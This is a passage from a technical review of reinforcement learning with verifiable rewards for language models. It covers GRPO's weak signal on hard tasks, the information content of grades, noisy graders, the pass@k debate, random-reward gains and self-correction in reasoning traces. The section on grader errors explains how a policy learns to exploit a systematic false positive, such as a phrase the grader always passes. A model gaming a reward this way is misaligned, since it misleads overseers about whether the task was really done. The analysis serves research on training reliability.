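An average success rate can hide how often every attempt in a group fails. A policy that solves half its tasks 20% of the time and never solves the others has an average success rate of 10%, and 51% of its groups of 16 attempts fail completely. If it solved every task 10% of the time, 18.5% of the groups would fail completely.

Groups that do contain a success also pose a problem. At p = 0.01, about 93% of them contain exactly one. The successful rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26, so half of the update's weight falls on that one rollout, including any parts of it that had nothing to do with the success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyzes this case and concludes that such updates are noisy.

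*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the size of GRPO's gradient has an upper limit proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The limit is therefore highest when the group is evenly split between successes and failures. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates the speed of learning on a single task for very large groups. With a perfect grader, the speed is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^{3/2}, where p is the success rate, so progress is about 127 times slower at a 1% success rate than at 50%.

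One remedy is to avoid using computation on groups without a signal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including drawing new groups, predicting which prompts to skip and shifting effort between kinds of task. These methods reduce the computation needed for training, but they don't help the policy learn tasks it never solves.

A curriculum, which starts with shorter or easier tasks, can change that. A policy with q = 0.99 succeeds on half of its attempts at 69-step tasks, which gives it plenty of signal. If practice on these raises q to 0.998, and the improvement carries over, success on the 458-step task rises from 1% to 40%. Another approach starts the rollout partway through the task. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the policy the beginning of a reference solution and finds that its success rate rises almost steadily as more of the solution is given. The method helps with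 problems that ordinary GRPO never gets right, but it needs a reference solution for each one.

Partial credit can also break the ties. If the grader gives 0.1 for each finished part of a task, a group can have unequal rewards even though no rollout completes the task. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so small differences count as much as large ones. Fifteen rollouts that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.2 get the same advantages as fifteen failures and one complete success. The intermediate scores therefore have to be a good guide to progress, because training can reinforce a small gain in them as strongly as a complete success.

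It is harder to establish how much these groups hold back a real run. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two GRPO variants across training checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of problems without a correct rollout. But a weaker model fails on more problems anyway, so the correlation does not show that the wasted groups caused the difference in performance.

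### How much information a grade carries

An outcome with probability x carries log₂(1/x) bits of information, so an expected result conveys little. The average for a pass/fail grade is

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits but occurs once in a hundred rollouts, and a failure carries about 0.0145 bits, for an average of 0.08. The length of the rollout does not appear in the formula. It matters only through its effect on p, as these figures for an agent with 99% reliability per step show:

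| Steps in the task | Success rate | Groups of 16 that all fail | Average bits per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 0.002% | 1.00 |
| 160 | 20% | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| 229 | 10% | 18.5% | 0.47 |
| 298 | 5% | 44% | 0.29 |
| 458 | 1% | 85% | 0.08 |

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford based an argument about the future of AI training on this limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a token still provides about 3 bits once the model can predict most text fairly well. A pass/fail grade on a reasoning rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent's rollout of a million tokens, the maximum is 0.000001 bits per token, and it keeps falling as tasks get longer.

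Ord hypothesizes that this limits the breadth of models' abilities. Pretraining on text about everything produced abilities that the developers had not planned, whereas reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on but conveys too little information to improve it broadly. Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and that finer grades could carry more than one bit. Ord also notes that bits differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

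The main reply, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), relies on this difference in value. It accepts the count of bits but points out that reinforcement learning can produce large gains within tens or hundreds of steps. It explicitly speculates that this is because most of the bits in pretraining concern details irrelevant to the task, whereas every bit of a grade concerns success. It also observes that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a target at every token. The speculation would also explain why reinforcement learning needs a strong base model, since a few bits about success can adjust a model that is already close to solving a task but cannot teach it a language from scratch.

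An experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* fits this account. The company trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. It compared ordinary training with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The smallest add-on, with about 3 million weights, did as well as training the whole model. This result shows that a very small change to the model can be enough, though it does not measure how much information the model absorbed. At one bit per rollout, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most two thirds of a megabyte, and its AIME score rose by 62 points.

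Despite their dispute over inefficiency, both sides expect the largest gains on the tasks that the training rewards. Neither side's count of bits shows how far those gains will spread to other tasks.

Ord later used OpenAI's published results to estimate, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that matching the gain from 100 times more computation when answering takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the estimate rests on little data and that training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The limit on bits would not by itself explain Ord's estimate, because a fixed shortage of information per token multiplies the computation needed for training by a constant factor but does not make each further improvement harder to get. Rollouts that grow longer during training, as R1-Zero's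 did, could account for part of the effect, because the same computation then yields fewer grades.

### When the grade is wrong

Real graders make mistakes. Let f be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong rollout passes, and m the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct one fails. Correct rollouts are a share p of the total and pass with probability 1 − m, while wrong ones are a share 1 − p and pass with probability f. The expected reward is therefore

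$$\mathbb{E}[r]=p(1-m)+(1-p)f=f+p\,(1-f-m)$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested training with f = 0.1 and m = 0.2 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. At these rates, the expected reward rises from 0.1 for a policy that is always wrong to 0.8 for one that is always right. GRPO removes the constant f when it subtracts the group's average, and the factor 1 − f − m, here 0.7, shrinks the signal. The signal would reverse only if f + m exceeded 1, which would make the grader worse than a coin toss.

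This derivation assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether the rollout is correct. Under that assumption, Rad and colleagues conclude that errors slow learning but do not change where it ends up. Their result also assumes unlimited training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

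Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds a complication. For large groups, Rad and colleagues show that the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is

$$\frac{1-f-m}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r]\,(1-\mathbb{E}[r])}$$

With f = 0.1, m = 0.2 and a success rate of 50%, this difference is 1.41, or 70% of the 2.00 that a perfect grader would give. At a success rate of 1%, it is 2.26, or only 23% of the perfect grader's 10.05, because correct rollouts are so rare that 93% of the rollouts that pass are wrong. False negatives do much less harm than false positives on hard tasks. With f = 0 and m = 0.3, which gives the same factor of 0.7, the difference at a 1% success rate is 84% of the perfect grader's.

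GRPO's standardization also cancels an obvious correction to the rewards. A trainer who knows f and m could invert the formula to get an unbiased estimate of the true reward, but Cai and colleagues point out that this only shifts and rescales the rewards, so standardizing the group removes it. The correction can have an effect only if it is applied after standardization or replaces it.

When the grader's errors depend on the text of the answer, they no longer average out. Suppose a policy solves a task 30% of the time, and the grader is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain phrase. If the phrase appears at random in 1% of rollouts, the false-positive rate is only 1%. But rollouts with the phrase always get a reward of 1, while those without it average 0.3, so GRPO makes the phrase more common. Once every rollout contains it, the false-positive rate is 100% and every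 reward is 1, so the rewards no longer push the policy toward correct answers.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between random and systematic errors and tests both in controlled training runs. A false positive that the policy can find and repeat gives it something other than the task to optimize. A systematic false negative is usually less dangerous, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers it, such as an unusual answer format, and still solve the task. An error rate measured before training does not distinguish between these cases.

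### Credit assignment

Even a correct grade applies only to the whole rollout, so credit assignment remains a problem. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, restores it and then fixes the bug it was asked to fix, the tests pass and GRPO reinforces all three actions equally. In failed rollouts, most of the penalized steps are correct. At 99% reliability per step, a failed 100-step rollout contains 1.6 mistakes on average if the agent continues to the end, and the update lowers the probability of the about 98 correct steps as well as the mistakes.

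On average, the update still points in the right direction. In the same example, the average reward is 0.366. A rollout with a mistake at, say, step 40 always earns 0, which is 0.366 below average. A rollout with step 40 right succeeds if the other 99 steps are also right, so it earns 0.370 on average, which is 0.004 above. Mistakes therefore become less likely and correct steps slightly more likely, but it takes many rollouts for this pattern to emerge from the noise.

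The number of rollouts needed grows with the length of the task. The policy gradient adds up one term for each step and multiplies the sum by the rollout's advantage. Suppose only one step decides the outcome. The choices at the other steps are unrelated to the grade, so their terms average to zero over many rollouts but add noise to any single one. If these terms are random and similar in size, the variance of their sum is proportional to their number. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 therefore multiplies the variance by about 100, while the signal from the deciding step stays the same. Averaging over 100 times as many rollouts would restore the original precision, but each rollout is also 100 times longer, so the total number of steps to generate rises 10,000-fold.

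GRPO's baseline removes the effect of a task's overall difficulty but not the noise from irrelevant steps, because it is the same for every step of every rollout in the group. Dividing by the length of the rollout, as *DeepSeekMath* does, shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. A separate estimate of the chance of success after each step would show where a rollout went wrong. Several credit assignment methods are designed to provide this estimate, but they require extra computation or another model that can be wrong.

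### What these calculations leave out

The compounding formula depends on what counts as a step, which might be a token, a command or an hour of work. The formula does not determine at which of these scales mistakes are independent. Choosing a different unit after measuring q on short tasks can change the forecast for long ones, so finding out how a model performs on long tasks requires testing it on them.

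The pass/fail calculations also treat all successes as equal, so a careful solution counts the same as a careless one that happens to pass. In the model of Rad and colleagues, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct method was most common at the start, because all correct methods receive the same grade. A theory of which habits spread during training therefore has to include more than the success rate.

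The largest omission in the calculations for GRPO is that they cover only one task at a time. For a single task, Rad and colleagues' equations imply that a policy with no chance of solving it can never learn to. But a model uses the same weights for every task, so practice on one can raise its success rate on another from zero. A curriculum depends on this transfer, and the equations do not predict how large it will be.

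## Experiments on whether verifiable rewards add new ability

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%, the model may have learned something new, or it may just be producing more often a solution it already found occasionally. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by training small open models on mathematics and programming, then comparing the trained models with their base models. Most of the comparisons use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because it counts solutions that a base model can produce but rarely does.

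### Pass@k before and after training

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RLVR does not teach new reasoning. Its mathematics tests covered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and several models with 7 to 32 billion weights from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. Other teams had already trained versions of these models by reinforcement learning, mostly using GRPO and rewarding only correct answers. The problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic to the 2024 AIME. The researchers also tested programming models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and a 7-billion-weight model that they trained on geometry problems with diagrams.

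Base and trained models got the same prompts, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the AIME, one trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points at small k, but the base model eventually overtook it.

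Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and measured it at several points (all figures are percentages):

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
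| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Nearly all the improvement on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the held-out ones, while held-out pass@256 fell by 4.4. The later training mostly fitted the model to problems it had already seen and reduced its coverage of held-out ones.

The lists of solved problems also suggest that training did not add new ability. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues then checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They resembled the answers the base model was most likely to give, though this check covered only two problems.

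The strongest form of their conclusion is that the base model already contains every reasoning path the trained model uses, and so limits what RLVR can achieve. They suggest that this limit comes from the difficulty of exploration. The number of possible texts is enormous, and an attempt that strays far from what the base model would write is usually nonsense and gets no reward, so training keeps reinforcing familiar approaches. Distillation does not have this limit, because a teacher can supply methods the student would not find. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had much higher pass@k than its base model at every value of k tested.

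### Objections to the pass@k test

One objection is that a model can score well at large k through lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest of the remaining 18. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found a valid solution for 5 of the 6 problems the base model had solved and 4 of the 6 the trained model had solved. These numbers are small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

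Coverage also fell less uniformly than the conclusion suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six update rules on Qwen2.5-7B, three of the six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the held-out competition problems, and all six did on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Most of these differences were under one point, so coverage had hardly changed. It fell clearly only with continued GRPO training.

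Reduced variety explains some of the fall, because a trained model's attempts resemble each other more and extra attempts add less. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained models sample more randomly, until their output was as varied as the base models', the base models still scored higher at large k. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little. Adding a KL penalty, which should keep the policy close to the base model, left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

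A more fundamental problem is that the meaning of "already contains" is unclear. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so literally no solution is ever new. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is about 1%, and in practice nobody would say it can solve the problem. If training raises the success rate to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises to nearly 100%, which a user would experience as a new ability even though training only shifted probabilities. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomically large k would make the test meaningless, and base their argument on base models succeeding within about a thousand attempts.

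Yue and colleagues' training run was also short, at 450 steps. With 128 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, it used about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. They leave open whether more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

### Longer training and harder tasks

*ProRL* (2025) reports that training with verifiable rewards can add new ability. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. It used a KL penalty, periodic policy resets, and controls to keep the output varied. The trained model rivaled larger ones on some benchmarks, and *ProRL* describes solution strategies that the base model did not show.

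Longer training is probably not the only reason *ProRL* got different results from Yue and colleagues, whose model lost coverage as training went on. *ProRL* also used more varied tasks and several measures to keep training stable. Its model was smaller, so it had more problems left to learn.

How hard a task is for the base model does seem to matter. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, using about 1.6 million rollouts for each model. The most common result was the one Yue and colleagues had found, a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell.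 Cheng and colleagues consider this consistent with *ProRL*, where large gains in coverage also appeared mainly on tasks the base model rarely solved.

They then compared the strategies behind the answers. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 responses from Qwen before training and 16 after, and had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to that question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search, which is much faster. These strategies may not have been new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

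Cheng and colleagues offer a simple model that can produce both results. The policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let π₀ be the base model's probabilities, S the strategies that training rewarded most on similar problems, and M the strategies that work on a new problem. If the policy carries out every valid strategy correctly, then after long training its success rate on the new problem approaches

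$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the base model tries exhaustive search 70% of the time, algebra 25% and binary search 5%, and training raises the last two by the same factor until the model no longer uses exhaustive search. If only binary search works on a new problem, the success rate rises from 5% to 5/30, or 17%. If only exhaustive search works, it falls from 70% to zero. The model has learned no new strategy in either case. Pass@k can therefore rise or fall only because training changed how often the model chooses each strategy, so a higher pass@1024 does not prove new reasoning.

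### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to train models on problems at the edge of their ability, where GRPO gets no signal if every attempt in a group fails. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, in three rounds each. At the start of each round, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by how soon it first succeeded. They picked 20 to 43 problems that the model solved very rarely or never, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They then ran GRPO on problems from a difficulty range chosen to include both hard problems and ones the model could sometimes solve.

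Averaged over two years of AIME exams and MATH-500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, where the base model scored 73.6%, compared with 55.4% after ordinary RLVR and 88.0% after the curriculum. But for Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

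Across the five models, the base versions left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems that their base models had solved, so the total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to 1.2% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

The result shows that training that includes RLVR can widen coverage, but much of the gain may come from the teacher. Each model saw between 60 and 103 teacher-written solutions over the three rounds, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues did not separate the effect of these solutions from that of the reinforcement learning. Some baselines also look too low. An 8-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored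 0% on the 2024 AIME and 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt, probably because many of its answers ran out of space or did not follow the expected format. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer properly.

### Random and wrong rewards

Some gains do not depend on the reward being right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training. After 300 steps, the gains were as follows:

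| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models mostly gained little when rewarded at random or for wrong answers, and some got worse.

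Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to a habit of writing Python code in answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and predicted its output instead. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without were right 28% of the time. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Starting every answer with a sentence that announced a Python solution raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model writes code often but badly.

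Random rewards can favor some habits even though their advantages average to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping, which sets limits around a token's starting probability. Clipping blocks updates that would push the probability further outside those limits but allows updates that bring it back, so random rewards on average push tokens toward where they started. But a token that starts at 85% can never reach an upper limit 20% higher, because that would be a probability of 102%. The only average push left is upward from below the lower limit, so tokens that were already likely become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance. The 2026 revision of the paper makes this clipping bias its main explanation.

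### Memorized test problems

A different explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem to complete. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a test published after the model.

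Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained models on them. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best score it had reached in 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with correct rewards, but did not surpass its best score in 16 attempts before training.

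This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen2.5, but weaker evidence that memorization alone explains the effect. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and the reward also differed, giving partial credit for answers close to the right one. The memorization and clipping explanations are also compatible. Wu and colleagues argue that if clipping makes already likely outputs more likely, and the model has memorized the answers, then random rewards will make it produce those answers more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea and proposes that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

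Other results are harder to explain by memorization. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though this does not address leaked test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results depended strongly on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. So random rewards can affect models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, provided the prompt elicits a useful ability the model already has. Gupta and Joshi reviewed the dispute in October 2026 and left it open, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

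### Experiments on a single model family

Much of the published research on RLVR used Qwen2.5 models, so these findings affect how much of that research should be interpreted. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed on other model families. A new reward that raises Qwen's MATH-500 score by 20 points has done no better than assigning rewards at random.

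The starting score can also be misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat format than with the bare problem. Much of its apparent gain from training only restored the performance it already had without the format. A convincing experiment needs a second model family, a control run with random rewards, test problems written after the models' training cutoff, and a baseline measured with the prompt that works best for the base model.

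Yue and colleagues meet only some of these conditions. Most of their models come from the Qwen2.5 family, and if those models memorized solutions to MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, the base models' pass@k would overstate how many of the problems they can solve by reasoning. However, Llama showed the same crossing curves, and Cheng and colleagues found lower coverage in mathematics with newer models. The pattern is probably real, but its size on the older tests is uncertain. Researchers also cannot assume that transfer results from one model family hold for another. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

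### How performance grows with computation

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on how far RLVR can go and how fast. They trained mainly an 8-billion-weight model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and set 1,000 aside. Every 100 steps, they measured the average success rate on these held-out problems, with 16 attempts each. The results follow an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

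R₀ is the success rate at the start, and R_C is the rate after an amount of computation C. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

The curve predicts performance well at two to three times the compute used to fit it. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely matched the result at 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Without such a fit, small experiments can mislead, because some methods that lead early level off at lower performance.

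Khatri and colleagues changed one thing at a time from an ordinary GRPO-like setup and found several choices that raised the ceiling, A. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generates the rollouts and the software that trains on them then computed more similar probabilities for each token. CISPO, an update rule that caps the weight of a token whose probability has changed a lot but still learns from it, also raised the ceiling. So did larger batches, a larger model and a reasoning limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, although the longer limit slowed early progress.

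Other choices, such as how the advantages are scaled and whether the policy keeps generating new rollouts during training, mostly changed the speed. But a component that matters a great deal in a weak recipe can matter very little in a strong one. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their finished recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling, within the error margin of 0.02. Even going back to the older update rule mainly made training less efficient.

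The ceiling does not settle the dispute about new ability because it describes average accuracy, not pass@k, and only for one model and one recipe on problems like those in the training set. It may not carry over to other tests, since runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their held-out accuracy was still rising. Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of curve and a simpler one, in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, and found that the reliability of the predictions depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

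### From small models to frontier training

Small experiments have shown that GRPO can raise accuracy while narrowing coverage, that random rewards can produce large gains, and that a handful of teacher-written solutions can accompany a wide change in what a model solves. They provide much less evidence about how often these things happen in the largest training runs. R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, according to Khatri and colleagues, and OpenAI increased the computation more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Khatri and colleagues' larger model matched the 8-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning, so a ceiling measured on a small model does not apply to a large one.

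It is also harder to separate base models from trained ones outside controlled experiments. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, avoided Qwen3 because its smaller finished models had learned from larger ones that had already gone through reinforcement learning. A comparison that starts from such a model measures only what a further round of reinforcement learning adds. Specialist models and distillation complicate the comparison further, since one model may learn from another what that model found by trial and error.

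Single-answer tasks leave out another source of new behavior, which is feedback from the environment. A model working on a mathematics problem receives nothing from outside until it is graded, so all its ideas have to come from its own weights. An agent gets error messages, search results and test output as it works, and these can lead it to attempts that the base model would hardly ever make unprompted. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction might overcome the limit they found. Frontier models have since proved open problems in mathematics, which rules out recall of a published answer, but the proofs do not show whether the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or search during the attempt.

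## What reasoning traces show about planning and self-correction

Reasoning traces contain the plans, calculations, doubts and corrections that a model writes while working towards an answer, whereas pass@k only measures whether answers are correct. Counting these steps shows what the model wrote, but not whether it affected the answer. To find that out, researchers have to change or remove the text.

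### Longer traces and rechecking in R1-Zero

R1-Zero began to correct itself as its reasoning traces grew longer, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often introduce these self-corrections. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same 500 mathematics questions to R1-Zero and its base model. Correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero. Wrong responses were longer for both models, averaging 1,039 and 8,206 characters respectively.

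GRPO may cause some of this growth, because it divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length, which gives long wrong answers a weaker penalty per token. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.00058 in a 1,000-token rollout but only −0.000145 in a 4,000-token one. When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division by length and by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not fall.

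This bias favors short answers among correct ones, so it does not directly explain why correct answers became eight times longer. But R1-Zero also solves harder problems than its base model, and these need longer answers. Length alone is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3-Base corrected itself before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched its responses for phrases such as "double-check" and also had GPT-4o-mini classify them, because either method alone makes mistakes. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote that it was overthinking and started again. Nearly all the base models they tested showed some self-reflection. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found it in a small Qwen2.5 base model, though much less often than in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero reflected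 more often than its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing behavior more frequent.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked how often open models wrote the word "wait" as they were trained. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 trained models still wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models adopted the word after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

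The Allen Institute released OLMo-3's intermediate checkpoints, which show when in training the model began to write "wait" often. It used the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining and 4.03 times after a further stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7. Kou and colleagues' own version of GRPO, run from the same base model, did not raise it.

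Training can also remove the word "wait" from a model's reasoning traces. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 traces with sentences that began with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it did not write the word once in 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Large gains therefore don't require the word, though the model may still have corrected itself without writing it.

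### Habits that predict improvement

A base model's habits may still affect how much it can learn. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

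Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviors in the traces: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. As Qwen improved, verification and backtracking became more common in its traces but remained rare in Llama's.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviors. Llama improved about as much as Qwen when the examples included backtracking. Examples that showed the right behaviors but reached wrong answers worked equally well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so length alone was not enough. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical web pages that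 were selected for the four behaviors and did not involve Countdown.

When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. This may be because the game, Countdown, rewards trying many combinations. The experiment is good evidence that a model's starting habits can determine how much it gains from training, but it covers only two small models and one game, so it is weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that such habits are necessary.

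Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts (for example, that a product was too high) and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of verification phrases would miss this kind of checking.

### Procedures and strategy

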